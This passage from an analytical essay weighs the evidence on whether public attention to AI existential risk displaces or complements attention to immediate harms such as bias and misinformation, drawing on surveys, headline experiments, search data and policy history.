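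Psychologists tested a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", during the pandemic. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents rated it a bigger threat than COVID-19. But *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other studies in which worry about the climate, online discussion of it and attention to climate news decreased. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival theory that worry about one risk spreads to others.

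A legislature's time is more clearly limited than a person's capacity to worry, because a committee that spends a morning on rogue AI cannot spend that morning on hiring software.

The second premise is harder to defend, because a limit on total attention does not show what gets cut. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about interest rates instead of one about biased software. Richards and colleagues themselves wrote that making extinction by AI a global priority would probably distract people from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration, none of which is an immediate harm of AI. They also conceded that discussing rogue superintelligence could draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, which would be a form of complementarity. The premise is most plausible for groups that work only on AI, such as a regulator's AI unit, where time for one AI risk has to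 come from another.

They also argue that rules designed with superintelligence in mind may suit present problems badly, even if officials had unlimited time and attention. For example, if researchers had to answer questionnaires about how their work might contribute to extinction, they might give less thought to whether their results were reproducible or their models biased.

Richards and colleagues thought that prioritising existential risk could make it harder to deal with known harms, and added, "The converse is not true." Limited attention alone cannot justify this asymmetry, since time spent on bias is also time not spent on superintelligence. They also need the claim that work on present harms reduces existential risk. In their example, public education and software that protect people from manipulative AI today would also help against a superintelligence that tried to talk people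 into deploying weapons for it. This is plausible for manipulation, but such measures would not help a developer stop an agent that breaks into other computers.

Some evidence supports the third premise. According to *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), the warning about a "risk of extinction from AI" was repeated in a speech to the European Parliament, and in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio became chair of one of the working groups on the EU's code of practice. The finished code requires signatories to assess loss of control but not false statements as such. However, the AI Act, which the code supports, already contained duties on labels and accuracy, so the code may have added a subject without removing one.

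Attention to existential risk can also provoke resistance. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called fears about human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The argument that existential risk is a distraction had thus reached a legislature, where it could lower the priority given to that risk.

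### A philosophical reply

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examined a different version of the argument, which they reconstructed from newspapers, blogs and interviews. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. In this version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
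- It lets technology executives dominate discussions of policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public debate towards the future.
- It leads politicians to concentrate on laws about future AI.

For each effect attributed to talk of existential risk, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether that talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. AI executives have a prominent voice, but so have executives in many other industries. Tobacco and energy executives usually played down the risks of their products, so talk of catastrophe is not what gives executives access to officials.

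For the fourth effect, they looked at California, where Governor Gavin Newsom had signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The veto is now weaker evidence against displacement, because in September 2025 he signed Senate Bill 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. But he signed the law on companion chatbots the following month, so California still offers little sign that one subject displaced the other.

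Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, which someone worried about extinction may think achieves nothing. Their objections to the distraction argument mostly show that critics have not proved that existential-risk talk caused the four effects. That criticism is fair, but there may still have been a smaller distraction that nobody measured.

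### Experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the argument on individual readers. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

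The researchers assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. Another read about immediate harms, and a third about benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines came from real articles, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

Participants then rated various outcomes. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this "capability" question might confuse an outcome's probability with its severity, so in the second they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and about impact. In the third, they asked all three questions.

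Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect on the ten-point scale in the third experiment was less certain. If extinction distracts, the same headlines should have lowered ratings for immediate harms:

| Question about immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
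|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The adjusted P value accounts for the effects that researchers will find by chance when they run many tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant. Only the first result in the table is significant, and it suggests complementarity, because people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm as well. The impact result from the second experiment is just above the threshold and suggests displacement.

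The third experiment did not reproduce that result, which is a good reason to doubt it. But half of the participants in the second experiment were British and all of those in the third were American, so an effect specific to British people remains possible. The third experiment also rules out a large distraction effect among its own participants. The largest fall in ratings compatible with its data is about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, calculated from the unadjusted P values.

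Immediate harms also worried people more to begin with. Participants in the third experiment considered them more likely than existential catastrophe and thought AI more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because an existential catastrophe could end humanity.

The experiments don't settle whether headlines about immediate harms distract people from existential risk. One group read only about immediate harms, and Hoes and Gilardi plotted how that group rated existential risk. But their article doesn't estimate how much those headlines changed the ratings, because they had set out to test whether extinction headlines distract from immediate harms. The main result doesn't answer the question either. Extinction headlines may leave worries about misinformation unchanged because those worries are already strong, while worries about extinction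 are weaker and may be easier to shift.

The experiments also differed greatly from the public debate. Participants read five headlines once and answered questions straight afterwards, while people in 2023 heard about extinction for months, often from commentators who told them to ignore other risks. Participants could also rate every danger highly, whereas a committee chairman with time for three hearings has to leave something out. In the University of Zurich article *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes stated the conclusion more cautiously than the title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

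*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* makes a similar distinction. It accepts the result as evidence against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but notes that the result does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

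### Searches, followers and grants

Grunewald tried to measure attention outside the laboratory in 2023, looking at policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, funding and a comparison with environmentalism. Swoboda and colleagues rely on that analysis for much of their evidence, so the two are not independent findings. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed being closer to people focused on existential risk than to those focused on current harms.

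The main policy evidence against displacement was President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Officials wrote it after extinction had become a prominent subject, yet it covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. The British summit at Bletchley Park was evidence for displacement, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, human rights and fairness. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence of crowding out, but thought that an international meeting would naturally choose global dangers. The organisers similarly said that existing international processes and national governments could best deal with misinformation and bias.

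The analysis of searches used a simple causal model. Interest in AI generally affects both interest in existential risk and interest in some other topic, such as copyright, and existential risk may also affect that topic directly. If the effects are linear, the model amounts to

*topic* = *a* + *b* × *existential risk* + *c* × *AI generally* + *other influences*

A negative *b* means displacement, and a positive *b* means complementarity. *b* is in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches usually vary. An increase of 0.3 would move a topic from its average level to about its 62nd percentile. The last column below compares searches in the months between ChatGPT's release and extinction becoming prominent with searches after that.

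| Search topic | Estimated effect (*b*) | 95% interval | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

Searches for copyright rose a great deal, but the model estimates that they would have risen more without the attention to existential risk. Grunewald considered copyright an uninformative topic because people look it up for many reasons unrelated to AI.

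The interval excludes zero for only four of the fourteen topics in the model. The estimates are negative for two subjects, copyright and AI ethics, and positive for a critic, Bender, and an organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. This could be chance, or the quarrel over extinction may have given critics publicity without making people more curious about the harms they described. Reporters who wrote about the pause letter often quoted Bender, for instance, and some readers would then have looked her up.

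The estimates assume that nothing other than general interest in AI affects both kinds of search at once. A single event, such as a Senate hearing on both extinction and copyright, could easily increase both, and the estimates would wrongly include this as an effect of one on the other. Grunewald admitted that such influences probably existed and called the evidence weak.

The remaining evidence shows no obvious damage to critics. They gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and a few, including Bender and Arvind Narayanan, gained them suddenly. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. Grants can take months to arrange, so this one might not reflect a change of priorities that spring. As for environmentalism, Grunewald was unsure whether concern about climate change had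 distracted people from air pollution.

The analysis provides a little evidence about existential risk and AI ethics but almost none about the truth framing, because none of its fourteen search topics was misinformation or chatbot error.

Narayanan, who co-wrote the essay with Lazar and Howard, later said publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He considered individual opinion and the groups that lobby for policy separately, and thought the feared distraction had occurred in neither case. In his view, people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI ethics had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's order, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

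### Whether everyday harms crowd out loss of control

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), an analysis of survey answers, provides the closest evidence on the two framings. People who feared that AI might become uncontrollable also tended to be more concerned about misinformation. This is consistent with the framings complementing each other, but a general distrust of technology or institutions could produce both worries. The finding also does not show which worry came first.

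Some people who fear extinction think everyday concerns could draw attention away from that risk. The commentator Anton Leicht opposes attempts to build a mass movement around AI safety, and in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* he warned that the field was once again "summoning spirits it cannot control". According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, he worries that such a movement would try to satisfy everyone and end up dropping existential risk. Crowds will turn out against data centres or for child safety, but the laws they demand may do nothing about catastrophic risk.

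His argument describes a different mechanism from the one in Richards and colleagues' essay. Legislators might pay more attention to AI than ever, pass a popular law on chatbots and children, and consider the subject closed. Attention to AI would rise while the chance of rules on loss of control fell. A bill's history might reveal this if legislators removed its clauses on loss of control to save the popular ones, but counts of articles or searches would not.

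Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First told Transformer that Congress would legislate on AI regardless, and that whoever organised would shape the result. If he is right, people who fear extinction could be excluded whether or not they join a wider movement, but staying out is more dangerous. Neither he nor Leicht cites a case whose outcome is already known.

Talk of truth could also weaken rules on control if governments use it to argue against AI regulation in general, as President Trump did in his December 2025 order on state AI laws.

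### Everyday harms as a route to wider rules

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) work for campaign and policy groups and want rules against catastrophic risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they argue that campaigners can get such rules by talking about harms that people already recognise. This would make the two framings complementary, in a direction that researchers have studied less than the reverse.

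A survey of 1,063 Americans in October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this fifteen times. Unlike the ratings in the Zurich experiments, this method forces people to choose between messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

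Their explanation is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast a process can accelerate, and find it hard to relate to events unlike anything they have experienced. A parent can imagine losing a child far more easily than a machine takeover. They report that Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until news stories appeared in August 2025 about suicides linked to chatbots. They admit that search data are volatile and that nobody has directly tested these psychological explanations on AI messages.

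The test provides little evidence about the truth framing, because misinformation was not one of the six themes. Loss of control was not a separate theme either, although Trippenbach and colleagues also report that around 60% of people in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI, about as many as worry about its effects on relationships or jobs. People may therefore take the danger seriously and still find messages about extinction unpersuasive.

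They next argue that when groups with different complaints all press for action, politicians have a reason to adopt general measures. They call this "policy demand". A campaign about chatbots and suicide could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits, liability rules and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. Their model is environmental policy, where worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security eventually merged into one cause.

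This is plausible because Gary Marcus and Vallor had already asked for many of the same checks to address quite different dangers. But the message test does not show that the wider rules follow. It measured which messages people preferred and did not require anyone to call a legislator or sign anything. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with politics, because they thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme may therefore produce less political pressure than its score suggests.

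Trippenbach and colleagues also overstate how far rules depend on public demand. They write that policymakers will not act against entrenched interests without it. Yet they report that very few people searched for "AI extinction" throughout the period. During that time, governments met at Bletchley Park and the EU's code required loss of control to be assessed. Officials can evidently take up a danger that the public rarely thinks about. Public concern about misinformation could therefore stay high, as it did in the Zurich experiments, while officials worked on something else.

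Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could stall once politicians had passed something narrow, such as an age limit or a content warning. California's law on companion chatbots is an early test. Its notices and reminders would do nothing about an agent that its developer cannot stop. The law does let people sue over violations, which is closer to the general liability rules that Trippenbach and colleagues have in mind, but it covers only companion chatbots. Legislators would have to extend that liability to other AI systems before the law could help with loss of control.
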